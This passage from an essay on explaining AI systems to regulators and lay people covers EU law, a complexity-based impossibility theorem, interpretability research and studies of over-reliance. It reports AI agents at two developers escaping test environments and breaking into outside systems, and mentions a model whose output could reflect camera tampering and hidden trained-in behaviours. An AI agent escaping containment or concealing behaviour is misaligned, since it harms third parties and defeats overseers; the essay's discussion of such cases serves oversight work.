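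- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

These supervisors work for the bank, so they are not overseers in the sense of regulators, legislators or judges. But the list is the closest the Act comes to describing understanding as a set of abilities. The developer has to provide for these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and enabling people to understand a system does not require checking that they do. The Act is stricter about some outputs. For example, if a system identifies someone remotely from their face, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, but they do not have to check an explanation of the match.

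National authorities receive technical documentation, which under Article 11 must be "clear and comprehensive" enough for them to judge whether the system complies with the Act. Annex IV lists the required contents, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of what people need to interpret the outputs.

The customer gets a concise explanation and the authority a comprehensive one, but the commissioner who signs the order may need something in between. Her engineers can read several hundred pages about the bank's system, while she may have only an hour and no background in statistics. The documentation rules don't distinguish between these readers within the authority. Article 21 requires companies to answer authorities in a language they can easily understand, but this refers to an official EU language, such as Estonian, and doesn't require plain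 wording.

The European Commission's AI Office directly supervises many AI systems, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own *general-purpose models*, which can do many different kinds of task. EU law lets the Office order a company to provide access to such a system and "explanations relating to" it. The Office's inspectors can question staff and record the answers, and it can appoint outside experts to help. It can also fine a company for giving misleading information, even if the company was free not to answer.

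A developer might break the law by giving the AI Office an explanation that is true but misleading, like the thatch seller's remark about the drought. A fine for misleading answers could deter such explanations.

### What the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission has separate powers over the general-purpose models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information from their developers, test the models and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

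The first test of these powers concerns incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During testing, AI agents at both companies got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The companies volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

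By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had answered two requests for information from the Commission. According to 黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, the second request asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission would not publish the number of incidents. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which it might open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

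None of these reported questions is about why the agents behaved as they did. That makes some sense, because the Commission must first establish whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. 黃 reports that the lawyer Barry Scannell thinks the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, while an unnamed Commission official says it applies once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. If the official is right, the number of incidents that reached the EU matters a great deal, and the companies' risk assessments may show whether they took enough care.

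A legislator who wants to prevent similar incidents would need to ask what led the agents to leave their test environments, and whether other companies train or test their agents in the same way.

### How the standards compare

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles for explainable AI in 2021. The first three are that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that its intended audience should be able to understand those reasons, and that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth is that a system should operate only in conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. None of the five conditions for an adequate explanation directly matches this principle, but a regulator who licenses a system for a new region would want to know the system's limits.

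The table compares NIST's principles and the legal standards with the five conditions. "Stated" means the standard requires something close to the condition, and "open" means it does not settle whether the condition must be met.

| Standard | Answers the question asked | True of the system | Connects with what the explainee knows | Supports the inferences needed | The explainee can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
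| GDPR, Article 15 | Partly: it covers her result, but not every comparison she might want | Stated: what the company "actually applied" | Stated: concise and plain | Stated: she can contest the decision | Open |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly: the system's role and the main elements | Open | Stated: "clear and meaningful" | Open | Open |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Partly: fixed topics | Partly: staff must be able to interpret output correctly | Stated: staff can "properly understand" | Stated: staff can overrule or stop the system | Partly: staff can watch for anomalies |
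| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Partly: fixed topics, though authorities can ask for more | Stated: fines for misleading answers | Partly: "clear", but for an unspecified reader | Stated: the authority can judge compliance | Partly: the authority can ask for the system's logs |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Stated: the Office chooses the questions | Stated: fines for misleading answers | Open | Open | Stated: access, inspections and outside experts |
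| US Regulation B | Partly: the principal reasons for refusal | Stated: the lender's actual reasons | Open: the applicant may not see why a reason matters | Open | Open |
| NIST's principles | Open | Stated | Stated | Open | Open |

Authorities have the strongest powers to check an explanation, while the clearest requirements for plain language protect customers. This division is reasonable if the authority checks explanations on the customer's behalf. It helps a lay commissioner less, because she can test the bank's explanation but has no right to one written for a non-expert.

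Most of the standards require true explanations, which presumes that the company knows why its system behaved as it did. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators have long assumed that a firm can foresee its risks, control them and explain any failure. AI agents weaken this assumption because they choose their own means of reaching a goal. A bank that buys an agent may not know about a risk that the developer created, and the developer may not know about it either. The difficulty is especially clear in Britain, where financial rules make individual managers responsible. A 2026 review for the UK's financial regulator warned that the regulator might be unable to identify who was responsible for a decision made with AI.

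The AI Act partly addresses this problem by usually requiring a company that supplies an AI model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. But neither such a contract nor the Court of Justice's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse can produce knowledge that nobody has. One theorem is said to make some legal demands for explanation impossible to meet, and Mahale doubts that two competent analysts would submit the same account of one model.

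None of the standards specifies how to check whether the person given an explanation has understood it. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act weakened the general duty in Article 4, which had required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Organisations must now support its development, but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level" of it in anyone. The legislators wanted to spare smaller companies the burden, and testing every employee or customer would be expensive.

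A company could instead test its standard explanation on a few dozen people before using it, for example by asking them which change to an application would have reversed the decision. Without such a test, officials and judges have to guess from the text how a lay person would understand it, and they may disagree. In CK's case, a federal court found the agency's explanation inadequate, but the City of Vienna found it sufficient. Nothing in the Court of Justice of the European Union's account of the dispute suggests that either asked her what she had understood.

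## Can a model's workings be put simply without becoming false?

Most of the legal standards require an explanation to be accurate, and many also require it to be easy to understand. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that no explanation of a complicated AI system can meet both demands. The underlying theorem is sound, but Rao's conclusion for regulators goes further than it supports.

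### A shorter program must differ somewhere

Rao treats an AI system as a function f that turns every possible input into an output. An explanation is a second function, g, which approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*: K(g) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes g for every input. If K(g) is below some limit, Rao counts g as something people can understand. The theorem is:

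If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

The constant c depends only on the programming language. An explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong about at least one input. Suppose the explanation g is simpler than the model f but gives the same output for every input. Then the short program that computes g also computes f. But K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, so no shorter one exists, and g must differ from f on some input.

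Suppose a bank's system looks only at an applicant's debts as a percentage of her income, in whole numbers from 0 to 99, and at which of 100 districts she lives in. There are then 10,000 kinds of applicant. The system refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income, except in district 17, where the limit is 30 per cent. A loan officer explains, "We refuse people whose debts are over 40 per cent and approve the rest." Her rule is shorter than the system's, but it is wrong about ten kinds of applicant, those in district 17 with debts of 31 to 40 per cent. She can correct it only by adding the exception, which makes it as long as the system's rule.

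Rao derives from this theorem a "regulatory impossibility" result, which states that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. A government must therefore ban systems that are too complicated to explain, accept explanations that are sometimes wrong, or accept that people will not understand the systems. Rao suggests that Article 13, the AI Act's rule on instructions, may set contradictory requirements for complex systems.

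### How much error the theorem guarantees

The theorem shows that a simple explanation contains some error. Rao also needs the error to stop being negligible as models become more complex, and the proof does not establish this. Rao's lower limit on the error is the smallest possible gap between two different outputs. If a bank's scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, that gap is one point. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong by at least one point for at least one applicant, and this minimum stays the same however large the model becomes. The loan officer's rule is right for 99.9 per cent of the kinds of applicant, and the proof does not rule out an equally accurate short account of a much larger system.

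Short accounts of large models would often do far worse. Nobody could write a page that predicted everything a chatbot will write. The theorem does not give the size of such a page's errors, so someone would have to measure them.

Rao also assumes that a capable system must be complex. A program that tried every possible continuation of a chess game would play perfectly, given enough time, and a competent programmer could write it in a few pages. By Rao's measure, it is far simpler than a trained network. Yet if it sacrificed its queen, we might have no idea why, because the reason would depend on billions of later positions.

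So a short program can be hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain AI systems' behaviour mathematically, gives another example in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. The rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in the cells' behaviour may require following a particular pattern of 250 cells. Long programs can also be easy to understand. If a bank's program refused everyone on a list of 50,000 names, it would have to contain the whole list, but anyone could understand what it did.

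Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that understanding involves compression, since someone who understands a pendulum can replace a long table of positions with one equation. They add that not every compression helps, because zipping a document does not obviously make it easier to understand. Rao acknowledges this gap and lists finding a measure of complexity that fits human thinking as an open problem.

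### A copy of the model and an answer to a question

Rao's definition requires an explanation to give an output for every input, which makes the explanation a simplified copy of the model. Overseers rarely want such a copy. If a woman asks why the bank refused her but not her brother, the officer can reply that her debts are 45 per cent of her income and his are 20 per cent of his. That reply gives no output for anyone else, so the theorem does not apply to it.

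The theorem also does not rule out short general statements that are true without exception but leave the outcome open in some cases. "The system refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income" is true of all 10,000 kinds of applicant, including those in district 17. The officer's only mistake was to add that it approves everyone else.

Rao's results on *local* explanations, which cover only inputs close to a particular one, support a more modest approach. Rao proves that the best simple explanation of a small region is on average at least as accurate as the best simple explanation of the whole model, when each is judged by its largest error. If the model's score changes gradually enough, a single number can describe the whole region. This holds when the most the score can change per unit of input, multiplied by the region's radius, is no more than the error we will tolerate.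 For example, if a score changes by at most 2 points for each percentage point of debt, and an error of 5 points is acceptable, one score is accurate enough for everyone whose debts are within 2.5 percentage points of the woman's.

"Applicants like you score about 70" would then be simple and accurate, but it would not answer her question, because it gives no cause and she could not tell from it what to change.

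Rao claims that a wider region needs little extra complexity, but the proof does not support this. Suppose the system uses ten facts about each applicant, all with the same effect on the score, and the radius grows from 2.5 to 25. The region now contains roughly ten billion smaller regions, because L × r ÷ δ is 10 and there are ten dimensions. Each smaller region may need its own score. Rao assumes that a short program could return the right score for each without storing the scores, but does not say where the program would get them.

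Real data may allow shorter explanations. Incomes, rents and mortgages tend to rise together, so actual applicants show only a small share of the possible combinations. Rao shows that if a system takes in 1,000 facts but the data lie close to a ten-dimensional structure, the upper limit on the length of an adequate explanation grows with an exponent of ten instead of 1,000.

Rao's advice to regulators, which is more useful than the impossibility result, is to specify for each purpose which inputs matter, how much error they will tolerate, what form the explanation should take and how complex it may be. This fits Nyrup and Robinson's definition of explainability. The officer's rule, for example, contains no error for an applicant in district 3, but it omits what a regulator needs to know to compare districts.

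### What a simplification may leave out

Scientists often explain things using assumptions they know to be false. Physicists explain why halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure by treating the molecules as if they never collided, though they collide constantly. Michael Strevens defends such *idealisations*. The collisions don't affect how pressure depends on volume, and ignoring them is a way of telling the reader so. A student who learns the simplified story understands the gas better than one given a record of every collision.

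By the same reasoning, the officer may leave out the exception for district 17 when she explains a refusal to an applicant from district 3, because it made no difference to that decision. But if a regulator asks why people in district 17 fare worse than people elsewhere with the same finances, the exception is the entire reason. The simplified rule is right about 99.9 per cent of cases whichever of them is asking, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the simplification is acceptable.

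The audience also has to know whether an explanation is simplified. Physics students soon learn that molecules collide, so an explanation that ignores collisions doesn't mislead them for long. A regulator who hears the officer's rule has no reason to suspect an exception, and will take the rule for a complete description. The officer could avoid misleading her by adding three words, "outside district 17".

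ARC describes a case in which a simplification could hide a danger. An AI model predicts what a camera will show, and it often predicts a smiling human face. It might do so because a person will be standing there, or because someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of one. "The model predicts a face" is easy to understand and true in both cases, but an overseer who relies on the camera to check that people are safe needs to know which case she is in. ARC therefore wants explanations specific enough to tell the two apart.

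ARC does not require that people be able to read an explanation of a model's behaviour. It suggests that an explanation of one simple regularity in GPT-3, an early language model, might involve as many numbers as the model itself, which has 175 billion. It expects that finding an explanation people can understand will be significantly harder than finding any explanation. ARC plans to have software use the explanation to check whether a new instance of the behaviour has the usual cause. If that worked, an overseer could learn that a face had appeared on camera for an unusual reason, even if nobody could show her the full explanation behind the warning.

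Engineers can test whether an omission matters, for example by changing only the district on a thousand applications and seeing whether any decisions change. But somebody has to suspect the district first, and an explanation of a large network could leave out more things than anyone could test from outside. This is one reason researchers look at the network's internal parts.

### Circuits, and whether analysts agree on them

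Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account of a network *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer. Two clerks may both find that 12 × 15 is 180, one by repeated addition and the other from a printed table. A description of the first clerk's method predicts the second clerk's answer but misdescribes how he got it, and the prediction will fail for multiplications that aren't in the table. Rao's theorem concerns only behavioural faithfulness, so an account that reproduces a model's outputs perfectly could still be false about its workings.

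Mechanistic interpretability aims at explanatory faithfulness, and one of its main products is the *circuit*, the set of connections inside a model that appears to produce a behaviour. A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and a block of simple units that processes the information at each word. To find a circuit, researchers disable or replace the signals between these components and see whether the behaviour persists. For example, a model may complete "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Ann". In the circuit for this behaviour, some heads might detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others reduce the chance of repeating it, and others copy the remaining name.

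That account is easy to follow because someone has translated it into ordinary concepts. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describe this translation as a critical bottleneck. They give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of what a developer learns from current methods. They note that people outside the field often lack the expertise to use these methods, and that policymakers instead rely on summaries of how a whole system performs.

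Mahale tested whether analysts studying the same model would produce the same account. The model was GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 32,491 connections between its components, and the task was completing sentences like the one about Ann and Tom. An analyst has to choose, among other things, a procedure for finding the circuit, a signal to replace a disabled one, a measure of whether the behaviour has survived, and a circuit size to accept. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the plan in advance.

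One of the seven search procedures crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement like those a company might put in the AI Act's technical documentation. Each statement specified which layers contributed most (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit had few or many components.

The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that early layers did the work and that it was spread over many components. The next most common, from 28.5 per cent, was that late layers did it with few components. Two analyses chosen at random usually gave different statements, and restricting the analysts' freedom only partly solved the problem:

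| What the comparison held fixed | Pairs of analyses that gave different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The measure of whether the behaviour survived | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size, which the statement also left out | 27.1% |

To test whether the different circuits were only different descriptions of a single mechanism, Mahale checked whether they got the same sentences right. Any two circuits agreed on about 60 per cent of the sentences, little more than their overall accuracy would produce by chance. Half of all pairs shared no more than about 4 per cent of their connections.

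These figures come from one small model and one task, and more than half of the surviving circuits came from a single measure. A planned repeat on a second model, Pythia-160m, had not been run when Mahale published the results in August 2026. The methods did detect something real, since the circuits they found led to conflicting statements 27 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for randomly chosen circuits of the same size.

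Even so, the study reveals a problem that Rao's theorem does not address. "Early layers do the work" is simple, but an overseer who read it in a company's documentation could not tell from it that an equally competent analyst might have written "late layers". A company could also try several settings and submit the most convenient result, as Bordt and colleagues warned about other explanation programs. Mahale proposes that anyone filing such a statement should list the defensible settings and report what share of them support it. Even a commissioner who doesn't know what a layer is can understand that only 41 per cent of reasonable analyses agree.

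### Neurons that people can read

Circuits would be easier to explain if their smallest parts had recognisable meanings. The obvious candidates are *neurons*, the simple units inside each layer's processing block. Each neuron outputs a single number, which is far from zero when the neuron responds strongly to something in the text. For years most researchers thought neurons were poor candidates. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding".

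The leading theory, *superposition*, was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that model instead. This makes an explanation harder to trust, because it describes an approximation of the system and an overseer has to hope the approximation is good.

Several findings from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's activity can be described about as compactly with its neurons as with the features of a second model, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, that about 90 per cent of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting each neuron's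 positive and negative responses separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an earlier model.

Part of the improvement comes from looking at what a neuron contributes as well as what triggers it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that responds to two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", which links the two because the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of what triggers the neuron did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

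*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in ordinary language. Another model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a lenient test, because a passage about Colorado, say, is much easier to tell apart from random text than from a passage about Utah. The paper also found that some neurons really do respond to unrelated things.

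Cammarata calls the 90 per cent figure rough and says it depends on what counts as a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". Whether that is one job or three is partly a matter of taste. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the channel that carries information between layers, even if they don't overlap in the neurons.

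If these findings hold, they make individual parts easier to explain, but a model has very many parts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the smallest needed about 14,000 for each token (a word or part of a word), and the largest needed about 286,000. At ten words per neuron, describing what produced one token in the largest model would take nearly three million words.

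Explainers must still select what to include, but readable neurons may help them do it. Lipton's rule for causes suggests that the answer to a contrastive question needs only the parts that differ between the two cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden in the model. Such a comparison could give an overseer a short answer to why the new version does something the old one did not, even if nobody could describe either version in full.

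Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. It used to aim mainly to break models down completely into understandable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now concentrates on problems that will soon matter for safety, including finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours and explaining them to the public.

### Concepts that no person has

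All these methods depend on people having a concept that fits what the model does. The neurons that Cammarata could not interpret may only need more study, or they may respond to something people have no concept or word for. In that case, a faithful explanation could be short and still mean nothing to anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. It holds that when a network learns a method that works on new cases, people can understand that method.

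Chess offers some evidence. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. So a system can arrive at our concepts without copying them from us, at least on a problem that people have studied for centuries.

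In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that were new to human chess but still learnable. They then taught these concepts to four grandmasters, players with the highest title in chess, using positions that illustrated each one. In the paper's 2023 version, they reported that all four became better at solving such positions, and concluded that the knowledge was "not beyond human grasp".

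This is encouraging, but the group was only four people, all among the best players alive. People can also be skilled at solving positions without being able to put that skill into words. A grandmaster who learns to recognise when AlphaZero would give up a pawn for long-term pressure may not be able to explain this to a beginner. Ideas are also easier to test in chess than in most subjects that overseers deal with, because players can try a move and see who wins.

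Other proposals aim to teach people a model's concepts more generally, or to coin new words for them. Chess players already have words like this, such as "zugzwang", the predicament of a player who must move although every move makes things worse. A commissioner who has never played chess can learn the word from that definition because it combines ideas she already has. If learning a concept takes hundreds of positions and years of practice, a name will help the people who have learned it talk to each other, but it won't teach the concept to the commissioner.

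Rao's mathematics shows why new words help less than one might hope. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Mathematicians can ignore this constant because it stays the same however complicated the function is. An explanation of AlphaZero's move might be one line long in a language with the right vocabulary, but the commissioner would first have to learn that language in the hour she has.

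A new word can also mislead. Suppose the bank's engineers discover that its system relies on a pattern in when people make payments. No ordinary word exists for this pattern, so they name it "drift". The commissioner may think it means people are careless about paying bills, although the pattern might come from employers who pay wages on irregular dates. A meaningless label such as "pattern 12" would be harder to remember, but she would know to ask what it meant.

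An overseer may be able to use what experts have learned without acquiring the concept herself. The engineers can show the commissioner ten applicants whose payments fit the pattern and ten whose payments don't. They can tell her how much the pattern lowers a score, how often people who show it fail to repay, and whether it is more common in one district than in another. Her own staff can check each of these claims against the bank's records. She could then decide whether the bank may keep using the pattern in that city. But to judge whether the pattern would still predict repayment in a region where employers pay people differently, she would need to know why it works, and the engineers may not know that.

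## Do non-experts understand the explanations of AI they are given?

After the engineers show the commissioner which applicants fit their payment pattern, she may well say she understands how the system uses it. Researchers can record that feeling by asking her to rate her understanding from 1 to 7. To find out whether she has learned anything, they can ask her to predict what the system will do with a new application, an ability they call *simulatability*. They can also give her the system's advice on several cases, some of it wrong, and see which advice she follows. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice.

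These measures can give different results. A teller who has used the bank's system for years might predict its scores almost perfectly without noticing that it treats one district unfairly. People can also prefer one explanation to another without learning more from it. Warren and colleagues (2023) had people use a program that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Some participants read that a driver would have been under the limit if he had drunk less, and others read that he was over it because he had drunk a lot. The first group was more satisfied and trusted the program more, but both groups' predictions of the program's answers improved by about the same amount.

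Studies that record only participants' own ratings need careful reading. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss and Schmitt (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained AI decisions, with and without a language model's written description of the chart. With the description, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. Truss and Schmitt conclude that language models can help non-experts interpret such charts. That may be true, but a description that misrepresented the chart might have raised the ratings just as much.

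### Why people overrate their understanding

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own understanding predates modern AI. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
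2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it in writing. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was greater for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta) or the plots of films.

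One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. A legislator who uses a chatbot every day might mistake knowing how to get good answers from it for knowing how it produces them. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found the illusion among people who used an AI system that predicted whether borrowers would default. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, calls lay people's understanding coarse and full of gaps, but adds that scientists may not be so different.

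People also misjudge the explanations that others give them. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) described psychological findings to people and then offered explanations. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Some of each kind also included a remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the reasoning.

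In the first experiment, 81 participants with no training in neuroscience found bad explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, according to the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, but mentioning the brain made no difference to good explanations. Students taking an introductory neuroscience course were misled too. Later work found that the effect did not depend on the explanation's length or on jargon. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features people like in explanations whether or not they help, including extra causes and empty labels.

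A bank could exploit this without lying. Suppose it tells the woman that its system refused her because "units in the later layers suppressed the approval signal". If this means only that the network's last steps produced a refusal, the bank has just restated the refusal. Weisberg and colleagues tested remarks about brains, not neural networks, but a listener who knows nothing about networks is in much the same position as their novices.

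### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Studies suggest that explanations can make people trust AI too much, though they don't persuade everyone. *Sensible AI* (2022) cites a finding that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI system's output whether or not it is correct. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answers were wrong. It also cites a study in which people kept rejecting correct predictions even though the system explained them.

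Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured both effects in one experiment. They showed 623 people without medical training twelve photographs of skin and asked whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Everyone saw a program's answer, which was right for ten of the twelve, and how confident the program was. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

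The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their accuracy without the program.

| What participants saw besides the answer | When the program was right | When the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations gave the biggest improvement overall, 7.7 points, because the program was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, people would do better with the bare answer than with a written explanation whenever the program was right less than about 58 per cent of the time. The average is even less useful to an overseer looking for a system's mistakes, since written explanations did the most harm when the program was wrong.

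GPT-4V wrote justifications for diagnoses made by a separate diagnostic program. When that program mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out features such as an uneven shape. It rarely invented anything, but it often cited warning signs that were faint or only partly present. The experiment therefore shows how lay people respond to a plausible justification, not to a faithful account of what the diagnostic program had done. Xu and colleagues add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound more confident.

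Participants were also poor judges of the explanations' quality. Three dermatologists graded the explanations, and in the cases the program got right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar photographs was clearest among those they graded as poor. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

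*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment where the program's advice was right three quarters of the time. Participants who used the richest display followed correct advice in 77.4 per cent of cases, compared with 67.8 per cent for those who used the plainest. But they rejected wrong advice in only 35.4 per cent of cases, compared with 43.8 per cent. From these figures, overall accuracy was about 67 per cent with the richest display and 62 per cent with the plainest. Accuracy was higher because participants agreed more often with a program that was usually right, and they would have scored 75 per cent by agreeing every time.

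### Reading a model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *chain of thought* looks like the explanation a lay person would want. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influence later ones. They took the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

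They then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people with university degrees. Each question marked a sentence in the reasoning, and participants had to pick which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it. Participants averaged 29 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody reached 50. Most participants agreed on an answer for half of the questions, but that answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

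In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence says that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to consider what to find first. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but the model could write the marked sentence without it, perhaps because the problem gives the distance.

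This demanding test doesn't measure everything a reader might understand. Someone could miss the influence of that "Hmm" and still see that the model multiplied nine sprints by 60. The result matters more to an overseer who wants to know which consideration led a model to a decision. If she reads that a model first noted an applicant's address, then the applicant's debts, and then recommended refusal, she can't assume that the debts mattered more because they come just before the recommendation.

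Participants were right more often about DeepSeek-R1 (37.8 per cent of the time) than about Qwen-3 (20.9 per cent, which is below chance). Some models' reasoning may therefore be easier to follow than others', though 37.8 per cent is still low.

### Mistaking the model for the world

An explanation can be true of an AI system and still give people false beliefs about the world outside it. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in two experiments with 364 people in all, reported in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. The explanations described what would have changed the system's prediction, the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case.

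Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine facts about employees, such as whether they had an advanced degree, wore expensive clothes or owned an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used these facts to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also read an explanation for each fact, for instance that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

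Everyone then answered three questions about each fact. For the office plant, for example, they said whether they would expect employees with one to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend that Tom get one to raise his salary. In the first experiment, which had 93 participants, the explanations did not significantly change people's expectations compared with hearing the prediction alone, but they did make people more willing to recommend the change. So people had become more inclined to treat plants as a cause of higher salary, even though they did not think plants were a better clue to it.

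As a remedy, some of the 271 participants in the second experiment read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that a fact correlated with a high salary does not necessarily cause one. Participants who read both the note and the explanations gave recommendations similar to those of people who saw only the prediction. The effect in the first experiment was fairly small, but salary is a familiar subject, and Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large on subjects people know less about.

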